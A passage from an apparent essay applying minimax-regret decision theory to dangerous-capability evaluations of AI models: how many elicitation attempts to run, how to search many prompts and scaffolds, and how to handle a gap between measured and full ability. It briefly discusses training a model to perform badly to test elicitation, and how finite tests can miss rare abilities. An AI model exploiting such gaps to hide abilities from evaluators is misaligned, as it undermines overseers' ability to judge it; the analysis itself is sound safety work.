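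Epanomeritakis and Viviano similarly conclude that their own plan remains optimal after any result if the decision-maker updates the least favorable priors from the start of the study instead of choosing new ones. This is a reasonable defense of following the plan to the end, but it describes the evaluators' beliefs less well, because they never thought that the success rate was either 48.1% or 51.9%.

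A different approach is to use the data to rule out some states. Yamin does this for experiments in which a small pilot study determines how to divide the main sample between two groups. The experimenter waits for the pilot results, works out which standard deviations are still plausible, and minimizes the worst regret over only those, rather than choosing a complete plan before the pilot.

Evaluators who did this with failed elicitation attempts would eventually remove the dangerous state from the list and release the model, but the timing would depend on the confidence level they chose. At the usual 95%, they would remove the state after 150 failures, the same number of attempts as in the plan based on a 1% prior. That plan's worst regret is 5,150, far higher than that of withholding the model untested. To continue to 380 attempts, they would need a confidence level of 99.95%, and the only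 reason to choose that level is the size of the loss from a miss.

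## How long should evaluators look for an ability they have not found?

The plan of 380 attempts assumed that a model with the dangerous ability shows it in 2% of attempts. Evaluators who have seen only failures can't measure that rate. After 380 failures, they can be 95% confident that p, the chance of success per attempt, is below about 0.8%. But the failures hardly help them tell whether p is 0.1%, one in a million or zero.

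### If p has no lower limit

Suppose p can be any positive number, and releasing a model with the ability always causes the loss L, however rarely the ability appears in testing. If p is small enough, n attempts will almost certainly miss the ability. The regret for a dangerous model is then close to L + cn, so testing has only increased the regret.

Letting the evaluators decide by lottery whether to release the model doesn't make testing worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a plan ends in release when every attempt fails. The regret is the cost of testing plus (1 − q)B if the model is safe, and the cost of testing plus almost qL if it is dangerous and p is tiny. The evaluators could save the cost of testing by making no attempts and using a lottery that releases the model with the same probability q. The effort that minimizes the maximum regret is therefore zero, and the evaluators withhold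 the model untested or, if they use a lottery, release it untested with a probability of about 1%.

If p has a lower limit, the worst case is an ability with p at that limit, so the formula for a known p applies. At a limit of 1%, the evaluators should make about 690 attempts, which gives a worst regret of about 790. The recommended number of attempts rises as the limit falls, reaching about 870 at 0.76% (1 in 131). Below that limit, testing has a higher worst regret than withholding, so the evaluators should make no attempts. The elicitation figures in this section are worked examples unless a source is named.

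### What a finite test can't certify

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves a similar limit for a model that answers a large but finite set of questions. The evaluators want to know how many of these questions make the model fail. For a dangerous ability, a "failure" would be any question that brings the ability out.

The proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails only on a randomly placed block of neighboring inputs. Suppose there are a trillion possible inputs and the block contains 1,000 of them. Then 250 million queries have at most a 25% chance of hitting the block. If every query misses, the two models give identical answers, and any count the evaluators report will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

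Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't get around this. Knowing that the model is simple doesn't help either, because a small circuit can make a model fail only inside one block. Wu and colleagues prove the result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of basic logic operations, and expect a similar result for neural networks.

Estimating a model's average failure rate is much easier than finding its rare failures. For inputs drawn from a known distribution, evaluators can estimate the rate by random sampling, whatever the model. But even a failure rate of one in a billion may not be very reassuring if someone has a reason to search for the inputs that cause failures.

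Evaluators can certify a model when they know something that connects the inputs they tested with those they didn't. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether an odd or even number of chosen bits are switched on. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so evaluators who know that a model computes some parity function can check whether it is the right one with a few random inputs. If it is the wrong one, 20 random inputs will miss the error only about once in a million times. Knowing that the model computes a parity function in effect sets a lower limit of 50% on p. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model's dangerous abilities depend on the prompt.

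### If harm requires someone to find the ability

The zero-effort result depends on a strange state in which the evaluators could make a million attempts without finding the ability, but releasing the model is certain to cause harm. Usually someone has to find an ability before it can do damage. Suppose outsiders make M attempts after release, each with the same chance p of success as an evaluator's attempt, and the loss L occurs if at least one succeeds.

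The evaluators miss the ability with probability (1 − p)^n, and the outsiders then find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. The product of the two is the share of L that remains at risk after testing. It is small when p is large, because the evaluators will probably find the ability, and small when p is tiny, because nobody will. It is largest when (1 − p)^M = n/(n + M), where it equals

(M/(n + M)) × (n/(n + M))^(n/M).

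Only the ratio of n to M matters:

| Evaluators' attempts per outside attempt (n/M) | Chance that evaluators miss the ability | Chance that outsiders then find it | Share of L still at risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 95% | 99% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 91% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 39% | 9% | 0.035 |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 0.0037 |

Evaluators who make a tenth as many attempts as the public remove only 28% of the worst-case loss. To remove all but 1% of it, they would have to make about 37 times as many attempts as the public.

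When n is far above M, the share is close to M/(en), where e is about 2.718. The worst regret is then about cn + LM/(en), which is lowest at

n = √(LM/(ec)).

With the usual values (c = 1, B = 1,000, L = 100,000) and a single attempt by outsiders, the formula gives 192 attempts for the evaluators and a worst regret of about 383. With ten outside attempts, it gives about 607 attempts and a worst regret of about 1,208. The evaluators would lose only 1,000 by withholding a safe model, so they should withhold the model without testing it. Testing is worthwhile only if outsiders make six attempts or fewer.

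Real releases attract far more than six attempts, but a safe release is also worth far more than the cost of a thousand attempts. If L is a hundred times B, testing beats withholding as long as M is below about 0.7% of B/c. At $10 per run and $1 billion for a safe release, that allows about 680,000 outside runs. But for even 100,000 outside runs, the recommended effort is about 19 million evaluator runs, which would cost about $190 million.

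Here the number of attempts grows with the square root of the loss L, so a tenfold increase in L requires about 3.2 times as many attempts. When the evaluators knew p, the same increase added only 115 attempts.

These results are too strict because they assume that a model with the ability has no benefits, even if nobody ever finds the ability. In the worst case for the 192-attempt plan, p, the chance that a single outside attempt finds the ability, is about 0.5%. A developer who knew this would release the model, expecting a benefit of about 995 and a loss of about 520. Counting the benefit lowers the recommended effort for one outside attempt to about 87 attempts, with a worst regret of about 264. With ten outside attempts, a test of about 570 attempts now narrowly beats withholding, with a worst regret of about 933. The break-even point moves from six outside attempts to eleven, but the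 general conclusion is the same.

The assumption that everyone's attempts are equally good matters much more. Evaluators may have a copy of the model without its safeguards, or they may be able to fine-tune it when the public can't. If one of their attempts is worth 100 outside ones, 100 outside attempts call for the same 192 tests as a single outside attempt did before. Outsiders can also have the advantage, since some will have ideas that the evaluators never thought of. An evaluation team can't make as many attempts as the public, so it has to make better ones.

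Minimizing expected loss again calls for less testing. With ten outside attempts and no credit for benefits, minimizing worst-case regret means withholding the model untested. Suppose instead that an evaluator sees a 50% chance that the model has the ability and, if it does, considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. To minimize expected loss, this evaluator would make about 94 attempts and expect a regret of about 144, compared with 500 for withholding. But even if the model has the ability, this prior gives only a 1% chance that p is below 1%, the range that worries someone minimizing worst-case regret. A success rate of a fraction of a percent is not unusual for a model trained to refuse harmful requests, so this prior is probably too optimistic.

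### Choosing among many methods

In practice, an ability may appear only with a particular scaffold or after a particular kind of fine-tuning, so evaluators also have to decide what to try and in what order.

Economists study this as Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman introduced in 1979. A searcher faces closed boxes, each of which may contain a prize, and pays to open them one at a time. If the boxes are independent and the searcher knows each one's chance of holding a prize, the best strategy is to score every box and open them from the highest score down, stopping when a prize turns up or no remaining score is positive. A box's score is u − c/p, where u is the value of the prize, c is the cost of opening the box, and p is the probability that it holds the prize.

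*Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2026) drops the known probabilities and uses minimax regret instead. The searcher treats every arrangement of prizes as possible. Regret is measured against someone who knows where the prizes are and pays to open only the cheapest box that contains one.

For any search rule, some worst case has at most one prize. If an arrangement has several prizes, removing all but the one in the box that takes the least effort to open leaves the benchmark's payoff unchanged. The searcher may then take longer to find a prize or miss it, so regret cannot fall. The searcher therefore has to guard against a row with no prizes and against a single prize in the box they are least likely to open.

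When all N boxes cost the same, the best rule is to start searching with some probability Q. If the searcher starts, they open boxes in random order until they find the prize or run out.

- If there is no prize, the searcher wastes cN whenever they start, so the regret is QcN.
- If there is one prize, finding it takes (N + 1)/2 boxes on average. The benchmark gets u − c, so the regret is u − c − Q(u − (N + 1)c/2).

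Setting the two equal gives

Q = (u − c)/(u + (N − 1)c/2).

Starting reduces regret in the second case only if the prize is worth more than the average cost of finding it, (N + 1)c/2, that is, only if N is below 2u/c − 1. With more boxes than that, the searcher doesn't open any.

Stopping partway makes no sense under this worst case. Each empty box makes the prize more likely to be in each remaining box, so if the first box was worth opening, the next one is too.

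In elicitation, the boxes are methods, and u is the value of finding the ability. The model fits best when the developer will release the model unless the evaluators find something, or has already released it. Finding the ability is then worth whatever harm the discovery allows people to prevent. With u = 1,000 and c = 1, the evaluators should search only if they have fewer than 1,999 methods. The table also includes a variant that Auster and Che solve, in which every method works independently with the same unknown probability:

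| Number of methods | Chance of starting, any arrangement possible | Chance of starting, same unknown probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 99.8% |
| 1,900 | 51% | 99.7% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 31% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.004% |

Five scaffolds, ten sets of tools and forty prompts can be combined in 2,000 ways. If evaluators treat each combination as a separate method that might reveal the ability, they can easily pass the cutoff.

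Just below the cutoff, the evaluators still start searching about half the time, but just above it they never do. With a short list, the worst case includes some chance that there is nothing to find. In the worst case above the cutoff, the ability is certainly there, and the evaluators don't search because they have no idea where to look.

The second variant is closer to the case of repeated attempts with an unknown p. The evaluators hold a new lottery after each failure, so with 1,000 methods they nearly always start, but if every method fails, they try the whole list only about 27% of the time. The worst value of p is c/u, or 0.1%, at which the average gain from one more attempt equals c. As the list grows, the chance of starting falls to zero. This is the closest published counterpart to the zero-effort result, and it doesn't assume a loss of L from an ability that nobody could find.

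Auster and Che's benchmark has to open one box, whereas the benchmark in the elicitation examples needs no test. Using the second benchmark slightly raises the chance of starting, to u/(u + (N − 1)c/2), but doesn't change the cutoff. Even if prizes can be any size up to u, giving up immediately is still optimal when u is no more than (N + 1)c/2.

If the evaluators can withhold a model in which they have not found the ability, the earlier limit of B/c applies instead. If the list has fewer than about 1,000 methods, they should try nearly all of them, because releasing the model after skipping even 2% would leave a regret of about 2,000 if one of the skipped methods works. If the list is longer, they should withhold the model without testing it.

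In Auster and Che's model, adding a box never makes the searcher more likely to start if it costs at least as much as the cheapest existing one. They present this as an explanation of "choice overload," the finding that people offered too many options sometimes choose none. It seems perverse as advice to evaluators. Someone who minimizes expected loss can ignore an extra method, but evaluators using minimax regret may stop testing because a colleague has invented a new prompt. A team that had never heard of the prompt would have kept testing, though it would have been no better protected against an ability that only that prompt reveals.

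Differences in cost can restore the search by giving it an order. The searcher opens cheaper boxes first, may stop along the way, and groups boxes with similar costs into blocks that they search completely or not at all. Cheaper boxes come first because the benchmark payoff is highest when the prize is in one of them, so missing it there causes more regret. Auster and Che show that making every box more expensive can make the searcher more likely to start, if the new costs differ enough to indicate where to begin. This order depends on what the methods cost and not on which method is likely to work, though most evaluators would try cheap prompts before expensive fine-tuning anyway.

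The solution with a single hidden prize also requires the searcher to stick to the original plan. Auster and Che find that a searcher who knows in advance that they will reconsider after each empty box gives up at the same list length or a shorter one.

### Other rules for searching without a prior

Some approaches to unknown probabilities do not end in giving up. In *Robust Sequential Search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020) consider someone who draws offers one at a time from an unknown distribution and can always go back to the best one so far. Everything loses a fixed fraction of its value each round. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk compare what a search rule achieves with what someone who knew the distribution could expect. They judge the rule by the share of that amount it achieves, and they require this share to hold in every round of the search.

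In the simplest case, only one kind of offer is worth having, and the searcher knows neither its value nor how often it appears. The searcher should stop before each new draw with probability (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), where δ is the fraction of value left after one round. This guarantees at least half of the best achievable payoff. If δ is 0.99, the chance of stopping before each draw is about 1%, and the searcher makes about 100 draws on average if nothing turns up. When offers can take many values, a rule with the same stopping probability guarantees at least a quarter of the best achievable payoff.

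The lottery is essential because no rule without randomization has a better guarantee than never searching. A searcher who will always continue after a failure gets nothing if there is nothing to find. Past failures don't affect the rule because, as Schlag and Zapechelnyuk explain in their August 2020 draft, distributions arbitrarily close to those the searcher has ruled out remain possible after any sequence of results.

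The searcher keeps looking because the benchmark for comparison is someone who knows the prize's probability but still has to search. If the prize is extremely rare, even that person will wait a long time for it, and the delay destroys most of its value. Rarity has a similar effect on the release decision if harm depends on outside attempts, because an ability that nobody will find stops mattering. But a guarantee of one half is much less attractive when the stakes are catastrophic. The method also carries over only loosely to elicitation, where costs add up from attempt to attempt. The 2020 draft extends the method to such costs, but the final version lists them as an open question.

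Narrowing the possible distributions improves guarantees of this kind. Brown and Uru's *Data-Driven Sequential Search* shows that a searcher who fixes the number of draws in advance can guarantee about 37% of what a searcher who knew the distribution would get, whatever the distribution is. If the searcher knows that the values are spread evenly between zero and some unknown maximum, the guarantee rises to about 83%, and choosing when to stop based on the values drawn cannot improve it.

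*Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look* (Malladi, 2025) assumes instead that similar options have similar quality. The options lie along a line, like doses of a drug, and the searcher knows how steeply quality can change along it. To minimize worst-case regret, the searcher plans a set of well-spaced tests, runs one, and makes a new plan if the result is surprising.

Suppose, for example, that the line has length 1, the best possible quality is 1, and each test lowers the searcher's payoff by 0.01. With k evenly spaced tests, no point is more than 1/(2k) from a tested one. If quality can change by at most s over the whole line and every test finds zero, the best untested option can be worth at most s/(2k). The worst regret is therefore 0.01k + s/(2k). The best number of tests is 10 when s is 2, 20 when s is 8 and 40 when s is 32. If s is above 50, testing has a higher worst regret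 than taking nothing, so the searcher doesn't test. Malladi proves that this pattern, in which the number of tests rises with steepness and then drops to zero, holds more generally when each further test reduces regret by less than the last.

Several elicitation settings, including the token limit and the amount of fine-tuning, vary along a single scale. If performance changed gradually with the token limit, testing a few well-chosen limits would show roughly how a model performs between them. But in the AISI experiment where no model finished a simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, tests at 5, 10 and 20 million would all have failed. Evaluators could instead measure partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, which may change more gradually than success.

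For a finite list of options with no known similarity between them, Malladi finds the same all-or-nothing pattern that Auster and Che found. The searcher either works through the list until something good enough turns up or doesn't start. A short list or a low cost per test favors working through it.

### Where a lower limit or an order could come from

One lower limit on p follows from the costs. With the example values and M outside attempts, even a developer who knew p would release the model if p were below about 0.01/M, because outsiders would so rarely find the ability. This limit is easy to defend, but with a million outside attempts it is one in 100 million, far too low for evaluators to reach by testing.

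Experience with earlier models could suggest a higher limit. Evaluators could take models that are known to have an ability, apply each of their methods many times, and record how often each one succeeds. If the best method always succeeds at least 3% of the time, they might assume a limit of 1% for the next model. The success rates would also tell them which methods to try first. But the record would include only abilities that someone managed to elicit, and the limit is supposed to cover the ones that no one has. The best order for trying methods may not carry over either, since the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 in Starace's experiments depended on how hard the tasks were.

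Evaluators can also look for overlap between methods. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests needed to estimate a model's performance in all of many unrelated environments grows in proportion to the number of environments. If the environments share many of the same inputs, one set of tests can serve them all, and the number needed may grow only with the logarithm of the number of environments. Evaluators who have good reason to think forty prompts work in much the same way can treat them as one method, which shortens the list considerably, but if they are wrong, they may skip the prompt that would have revealed the ability.

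Knowing that an ability exists changes how evaluators should search for it. *Rediscovery* (Banchio and Malladi, 2025) compares a researcher working on an open problem with a student doing homework, who knows that there is a solution. The researcher may fail because there is nothing to find, but the student should always treat failure as a reason to try something sufficiently different, and should hold out for a better result as the remaining possibilities narrow. Evaluators are in the student's position if a credible outsider reports having elicited the ability but won't explain how. That report may be enough to justify withholding the model, but evaluators would keep searching to learn how to elicit the ability and whether they can block it.

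Evaluators should state the limit they choose with the result, as Wu and colleagues recommend for the assumptions behind any such guarantee. "No success in 690 attempts" means little by itself, but is much more informative if the evaluators add that they expect a model with the ability to show it at least 1% of the time, and explain why.

If evaluators can't defend any lower limit on p or shorten the list, the minimax-regret choice is to withhold the model untested. The criterion leads to a worse choice if the developer is going to release the model unless the evaluators find something. With no lower limit on p and harm that doesn't depend on discovery, releasing untested has a worst regret of L, and releasing after 380 failed attempts has a worst regret of L + 380. Minimax regret therefore favors releasing untested, because it counts only the worst state, where testing doesn't help. A developer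 in that position should still test, because 380 attempts would almost certainly catch any ability that appears at least 2% of the time.

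## What should be done when testing cannot reveal the model's full ability?

The 262-run plan measures how often a model succeeds with the evaluators' prompts and tools. Someone with a better scaffold may succeed more often with the same model. Suppose the true success rate, r, exceeds the rate in the evaluators' setup, m, by an unknown amount between 0 and g. More runs give a better estimate of m, but they don't show where r lies between m and m + g, because every run uses the same setup.

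Economists call this problem partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow the quantity of interest to a range. Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* describes the study of identification as setting an upper bound on what can be learned from a finite sample. A medical trial has this problem if its volunteers differ from the patients who will later get the treatment. Stoye's *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (2012) applies minimax regret to such trials, in which even a large sample can mislead.

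*Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) gives the simplest version. A decision-maker sees one normally distributed estimate with a known standard error, s, and knows that the true effect is within k of the effect the study measures. The elicitation gap fits if the evaluators use the midpoint of the range, m + g/2, as their reference point, since r is always within k = g/2 of it.

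The illustrative examples below apply the published formulas to the 50% threshold. As before, K = 100,000, σ = 0.5 and c = 1, and wrongful release and wrongful withholding are treated as equally bad.

### Why extra runs stop helping

Suppose g is 10 percentage points and the evaluators know that m is exactly 45%. The true rate r could then be anything from 45% to 55%. If they release the model with probability q, their regret is 5,000q when r is 55% and 5,000(1 − q) when r is 45%. The larger of the two is at least 2,500 for any q. In general, the worst regret can't fall below Kk/2, however many runs the evaluators do.

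It may seem that more runs would at least bring the worst regret closer and closer to this floor. In fact the evaluators reach the floor after a finite number of runs. Tetenov (2009), in *Measuring Precision of Statistical Inference on Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that the worst regret equals the floor as soon as the standard error is at or below 2φ(0)k, where φ(0) is the height of the standard normal curve at its center. This is about 0.8k. Since the standard error is σ/√n, the evaluators get there at

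n = (π/2)σ²/k², or about 1.57σ²/k².

More runs stop reducing the worst-case regret at about 157 runs if the gap between measured and full ability is 10 points, and at about 39 if it is 20 points. With a 10-point gap and only a few runs, the worst case is a model whose measured rate is somewhat above or below 45%, which the evaluators misjudge by bad luck. More runs make that mistake less likely. By 157 runs, the worst case is a model at exactly 45%, where the evaluators wouldn't know what to do even with a perfect measurement.

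If runs cost anything, the evaluators should stop a little before the limit, because the last few runs save almost nothing:

| Limit on the gap, g | Runs after which more are useless | Lowest possible worst regret | Best number of runs at a cost of 1 each | Worst regret including runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 points | no limit | 0 | 262 | 787 |
| 5 points | 628 | 1,250 | about 200 | 1,560 |
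| 10 points | 157 | 2,500 | about 110 | 2,630 |
| 20 points | 39 | 5,000 | about 37 | 5,040 |

With a 10-point gap between measured and full ability, going from 110 runs to 157 lowers the worst average loss from a wrong call by about 20, and further runs do not lower it. Halving the gap lowers the loss that more runs cannot remove by 1,250. Once the number of runs is adjusted for the smaller gap, the total saving is about 1,070, so a better scaffold that halves the gap is worth buying if it costs less than 1,070.

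The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution. In a 2007 paper on missing data, Stoye found the same result for treatments that either succeed or fail, when researchers can't observe part of the target population. By his formula, if they can't observe 5% of it, adding subjects beyond about 570 doesn't help. He called the finding unexpected, at least from an econometrician's point of view.

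Common measures of precision would lead evaluators to keep paying for runs. Tetenov compares minimax regret with one such measure, the length of a 95% confidence interval for the range. Judged by interval length, reducing the standard error is always worth 1.96 times as much as reducing k by the same amount. Under minimax regret, once the standard error is below 0.8k, reducing it further is worth nothing, while each unit reduction in k lowers regret by half a unit.

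Extra runs still help with some models. If m is 38% and g is 10 points, the model is safe wherever its ability falls in the range, and the only possible mistake is to withhold it. If r is also 38%, the expected regret from that mistake is about 425 after 157 runs and about 85 after 1,000. But the additional 843 runs cost 843 and reduce expected regret by only about 340, so in this example they aren't worth running even for a model that benefits from them.

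### Add half the gap

When the standard error is above 0.8k, the best rule is for evaluators to add g/2 to the average of their runs and withhold the model if the total is above the threshold. With a 10-point gap and a threshold of 50%, they withhold any model that averages more than 45%. Qiu and Stoye point out that, apart from adding g/2, the rule is the same as it would be with no gap. It is optimal to ignore a small amount of uncertainty about what the study measures, as long as the sampling error is large enough by comparison.

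After 110 runs, the worst average loss from a wrong call is about 2,520 if evaluators add half of g to m, and about 5,300 if they add all of g or none of it. Adding only half leaves some risk of releasing a dangerous model, because the true rate could be as high as m + g. Adding all of g would protect well against that, but evaluators would then withhold many models that are as weak as they appear.

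This symmetry depends on the two errors being equally bad. If wrongful release is a hundred times worse, as in the example with B and L, the margin should be nearly the whole gap. With a perfect measurement of m, a 10-point gap and no lottery, the evaluators should add about 9.9 points and release only models that score about 40% or less. The lowest worst-case regret any rule can achieve also rises, to about 8,260 if K stays at 100,000 for wrongful withholding. A release policy for a catastrophic ability should therefore use something close to m + g. Adding only g/2 is suitable only when withholding a safe model would be about as bad as releasing a dangerous one.

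Minimizing expected loss can give the same margin. When the loss is proportional to the distance from the threshold, only the average value of r matters, so an evaluator who thinks every gap from 0 to g is equally likely also adds g/2. One who thinks small gaps are more likely adds less. An evaluator using maximin still ignores the runs and withholds.

Evaluators often have results from several setups, such as plain prompting, a scaffold and a fine-tuned version. Montiel Olea and colleagues study a similar problem, in which a government is considering a policy that other countries have tried. The government assumes that countries with similar characteristics would see similar effects. If the effect in the most similar country could differ from its own by more than about 1.25 standard errors, one optimal rule is to use only that country's result. If the possible difference is smaller, the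 government can also use the other countries' results, giving less weight to less similar countries.

The first part also applies to elicitation. Once evaluators have passed the limit on useful runs with the smallest-gap setup, results from weaker setups can't lower the worst-case regret. Those results can still help evaluators find out why a model fails.

### When the evaluators have more runs than they need

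Developers sometimes have thousands of runs left over from other work. Applying the plain 45% cutoff to all of them raises the worst regret. Excluding the cost of the runs, the worst regret is 2,500 with 157 runs, about 2,950 with 1,000 and about 3,970 with 10,000.

In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Yata (2023) explains why a more precise estimate can make evaluators more likely to release a dangerous model. If the estimate is very precise, a model with a measured rate of 44.5% will almost always pass. But its true rate could be 54.5%, in which case the evaluators would release a dangerous model nearly every time. With fewer runs, sampling error would make the decision partly random, and they would withhold the same model almost half the time.

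Yata's solution restores randomization. The decision-maker adds random noise to the estimate until its total standard deviation is 0.8k, then applies the cutoff. As the range of possible effects widens, the choice gets closer to 50/50. Yata proves that a rule of this form minimizes worst-case regret in a much wider class of problems than the one Stoye solved, including problems with many measurements and problems where the unknown is a function rather than a single number.

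With 262 runs and a 10-point gap, the standard error is about 3.1 points, and the evaluators would add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. They could get the same worst regret by following the average of the first 157 runs and ignoring the other 105. This would probably be easier to explain to a developer, but the decision would still be partly random, because for any given overall average, the average of the first 157 runs depends on chance.

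Montiel Olea and colleagues studied rules that use only a suitable average of the data and never become less likely to adopt a policy as that average rises. They proved that when the range of possible effects is wide enough relative to the standard error, every minimax-regret rule of this kind sometimes decides at random whether to adopt the policy. There are also infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and they can recommend different actions for the same data.

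A weaker standard doesn't help to choose among them. Statisticians usually discard a rule if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. This leaves only rules with a single cutoff when the success rate is known and estimates are normally distributed, but it eliminates nothing under partial identification. Even a rule that withholds weak models and releases strong ones survives. Replacing it with a sensible rule changes the chance of release for some models whose measured rate is compatible with both safety and danger. The change helps if such a model is on one side of the threshold and hurts if it is on the other, so the sensible rule doesn't do at least as well in every state. This seems to show how little the standard demands, rather than that strange rules have merit.

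Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the minimax-regret rule that randomizes over the smallest range of results. Let y be the average plus g/2, minus the threshold. The rule is:

- If y is below −ρ, release the model.
- If y is above ρ, withhold it.
- In between, withhold it with probability (y + ρ)/(2ρ).

The number ρ is the positive solution of

ρ = k(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/s)),

with Φ as before. (One proposition in the January 2026 version of their paper omits the minus sign inside Φ, which would leave the equation with no positive solution. The proof and a later example have it right.)

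With 262 runs and a 10-point gap, ρ is about 4.1 points. The evaluators release any model that averages below about 41%, withhold any that averages above about 49%, and decide by lottery in between. They would withhold a model that averages 43% about 25% of the time. Yata's rule always leaves some chance of either decision, so even at 41% they would withhold the model about 6% of the time.

As the number of runs grows, ρ approaches k, and the chance of withholding approaches the share of the range from m to m + g above the threshold. A model measured at exactly 43% could have a true rate of 43% to 53%, so the chance of withholding it is 30%. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) supports this rule for data sets so large that only the gap matters. It recommends treating the estimates as exact and solving the remaining problem.

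Qiu and Stoye apply such lotteries to real data. They ask whether Colombia should raise the test score that students need for a college subsidy. The data show the subsidy's effect only on students at the current cutoff, so Qiu and Stoye assume a limit on how quickly the effect can change with the score. In five of the nine cases they report, the rule is to keep the current cutoff. In the other four, the probability of raising it is between 6% and 24%. They call their choice of limits ad hoc, and evaluators' choice of g could easily be ad hoc too.

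Minimizing average squared regret requires even more randomizing. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, find that the best rule by that standard always splits the population between the two treatments, however small the gap.

For a single release, all these rules have the same drawback as the earlier lotteries. Evaluators who pay for each run can avoid this drawback, because the best number of runs is always below the point where a lottery becomes necessary.

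### Repeating the test or improving it

The choice between more runs and better elicitation is an example of a general problem in data collection. *More Data or Better Data* (Dominitz and Manski, 2017) considers a planner with a fixed budget who wants to predict the average of some outcome between 0 and 1. A cheap survey reaches many people, but a known share of them don't respond, and the planner assumes nothing about the missing answers. An expensive survey gets an answer from everyone it samples. Regret in this problem is the mean squared error, and the planner wants to minimize its worst case.

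Let p be the response rate in the cheap survey, c₁ and c₂ the cost per answer in the cheap and expensive surveys, and B the budget (not the benefit of release). With simple predictions based on the sample averages, the worst-case errors are:

- cheap survey: ¼[p²c₁/B + (1 − p)²];
- expensive survey: ¼(c₂/B).

A larger budget reduces the first term for the cheap survey but not the second, which comes from the people who never answered. The expensive survey is therefore better once the budget exceeds

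(c₂ − p²c₁)/(1 − p)².

If 80% of people respond to the cheap survey and an expensive answer costs ten times as much as a cheap one, the expensive survey is the better choice once the budget exceeds the cost of 234 cheap answers. Someone who could afford 300 cheap answers should therefore buy 30 expensive ones. Dominitz and Manski find a similar threshold when the cheap method gets an answer from everyone but records only a broad interval, much as an evaluator might record which quarter of an attack a model reached.

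The idea is old. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reviewed Alfred Kinsey's study of male sexual behavior. They advised spending far more to interview a person who had refused than to interview a new one. In a 2018 article, also titled *More data or better data*, Dominitz and Manski complain that hardly anyone followed up on this advice. They doubt that pollsters would have forecast the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election noticeably better by asking more voters the same questions.

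The release decision has a different loss, but the trade-off is just as steep. Suppose the evaluators' usual runs cost 1 each and leave a 10-point gap, for a worst regret of 2,630. More thorough runs would be the better choice at up to about 16 each if they left a 5-point gap, and at up to about 37 each if they left no gap, even though the budget would cover only about two dozen runs at that higher price. Spending the whole budget on repeating one setup is probably a mistake, unless the team has good reason to think the gap is tiny.

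### Where a limit on the gap could come from

All of this requires a value for g. Comparing setups doesn't provide one. The 28-point difference that Starace found between scaffolds shows that the gap under the weaker scaffold was at least that large, but g has to be an upper limit. (At 28 points, incidentally, runs would become useless after about 20.)

Setting an upper limit on what people could get out of the model requires an argument about who will try and how well they can do it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how such an argument might go. The developer hires a red team to play the part of the people it is worried about, and argues that the team is at least as capable as they are. For example, 100 full-time contractors could stand in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably has more people than all such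 terrorists combined, and more skill. If so, what the team can get out of the model is a reasonable upper limit on what the terrorists could.

So g depends on the threat, and could be close to zero for lone terrorists and much larger for a well-funded state. According to Redwood Research, a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community, which a model with public weights would face.

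A limit can also go out of date as people publish better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can rerun the tests with the new methods and respond if the results get worse. After releasing the weights, it can still rerun the tests, but it can't take the model back. For a model with public weights, g would have to cover every improvement that anyone might make later, so a small value seems hard to defend.

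Even a strong red team can miss part of a model's ability. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations teaches a model to work the way people do, which may not be the way it works best. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Demonstrations are also expensive, so evaluators may have too few to bring out the model's full ability.

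Developers can check their elicitation methods by training a model of known ability to perform badly, then measuring how much of the lost performance the methods recover. If the methods consistently recover all but 3 points, that is some evidence that g is small. But the check can't show whether a model could do better than anyone has ever got it to do, because the developer has no known ceiling to compare with. Redwood Research accepts that elicitation may be imprecise as long as the developer leaves a safety margin. The half-gap rule is one way to set the size of that margin, but the developer needs a separate estimate of the imprecision to use it.

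### If no limit is credible

Evaluators who are unsure whether the limit on the gap is 5 points or 20 should use 20, because a 20-point limit allows every state that a 5-point limit does. Stoye's 2007 paper proves the corresponding result for missing data. Under minimax regret, researchers who don't know what share of the population they can observe should assume the smallest share they consider possible. If that share could be zero, they should ignore the data and toss a coin. Stoye found this unsettling, since the usual complaint about maximin is that it ignores data.

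The same thing happens to the evaluators if the gap between tested and full ability could be any size. A model that fails every run could then have a true success rate of up to 100%. With a threshold of 50%, the best lottery has a worst-case regret of 25,000, the same as a coin toss with no testing. Test runs don't reduce the worst-case regret, so the recommended number is zero. If wrongful release is worse than wrongful withholding, the evaluators should withhold the model untested or release it only with a small probability.

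Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, objects to research that gets an exact answer from strong assumptions, and prefers to report the range that credible assumptions support. An evaluator who assumes a gap of g = 5 points only because it permits a decision is making the mistake he describes.

A better approach is to work backward from the test result to the largest gap at which release is still the right choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues do this for studies that may have left out an important variable, and call the result a decision-theoretic breakdown point. Suppose a model averages 45% over 262 runs. A gap of more than 5 points could put it above the threshold, but if the two errors are equally bad, minimax regret supports releasing it outright for any gap up to about 7.9 points. For gaps between 7.9 and 10 points, the least-randomizing rule still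 makes release more likely than not.

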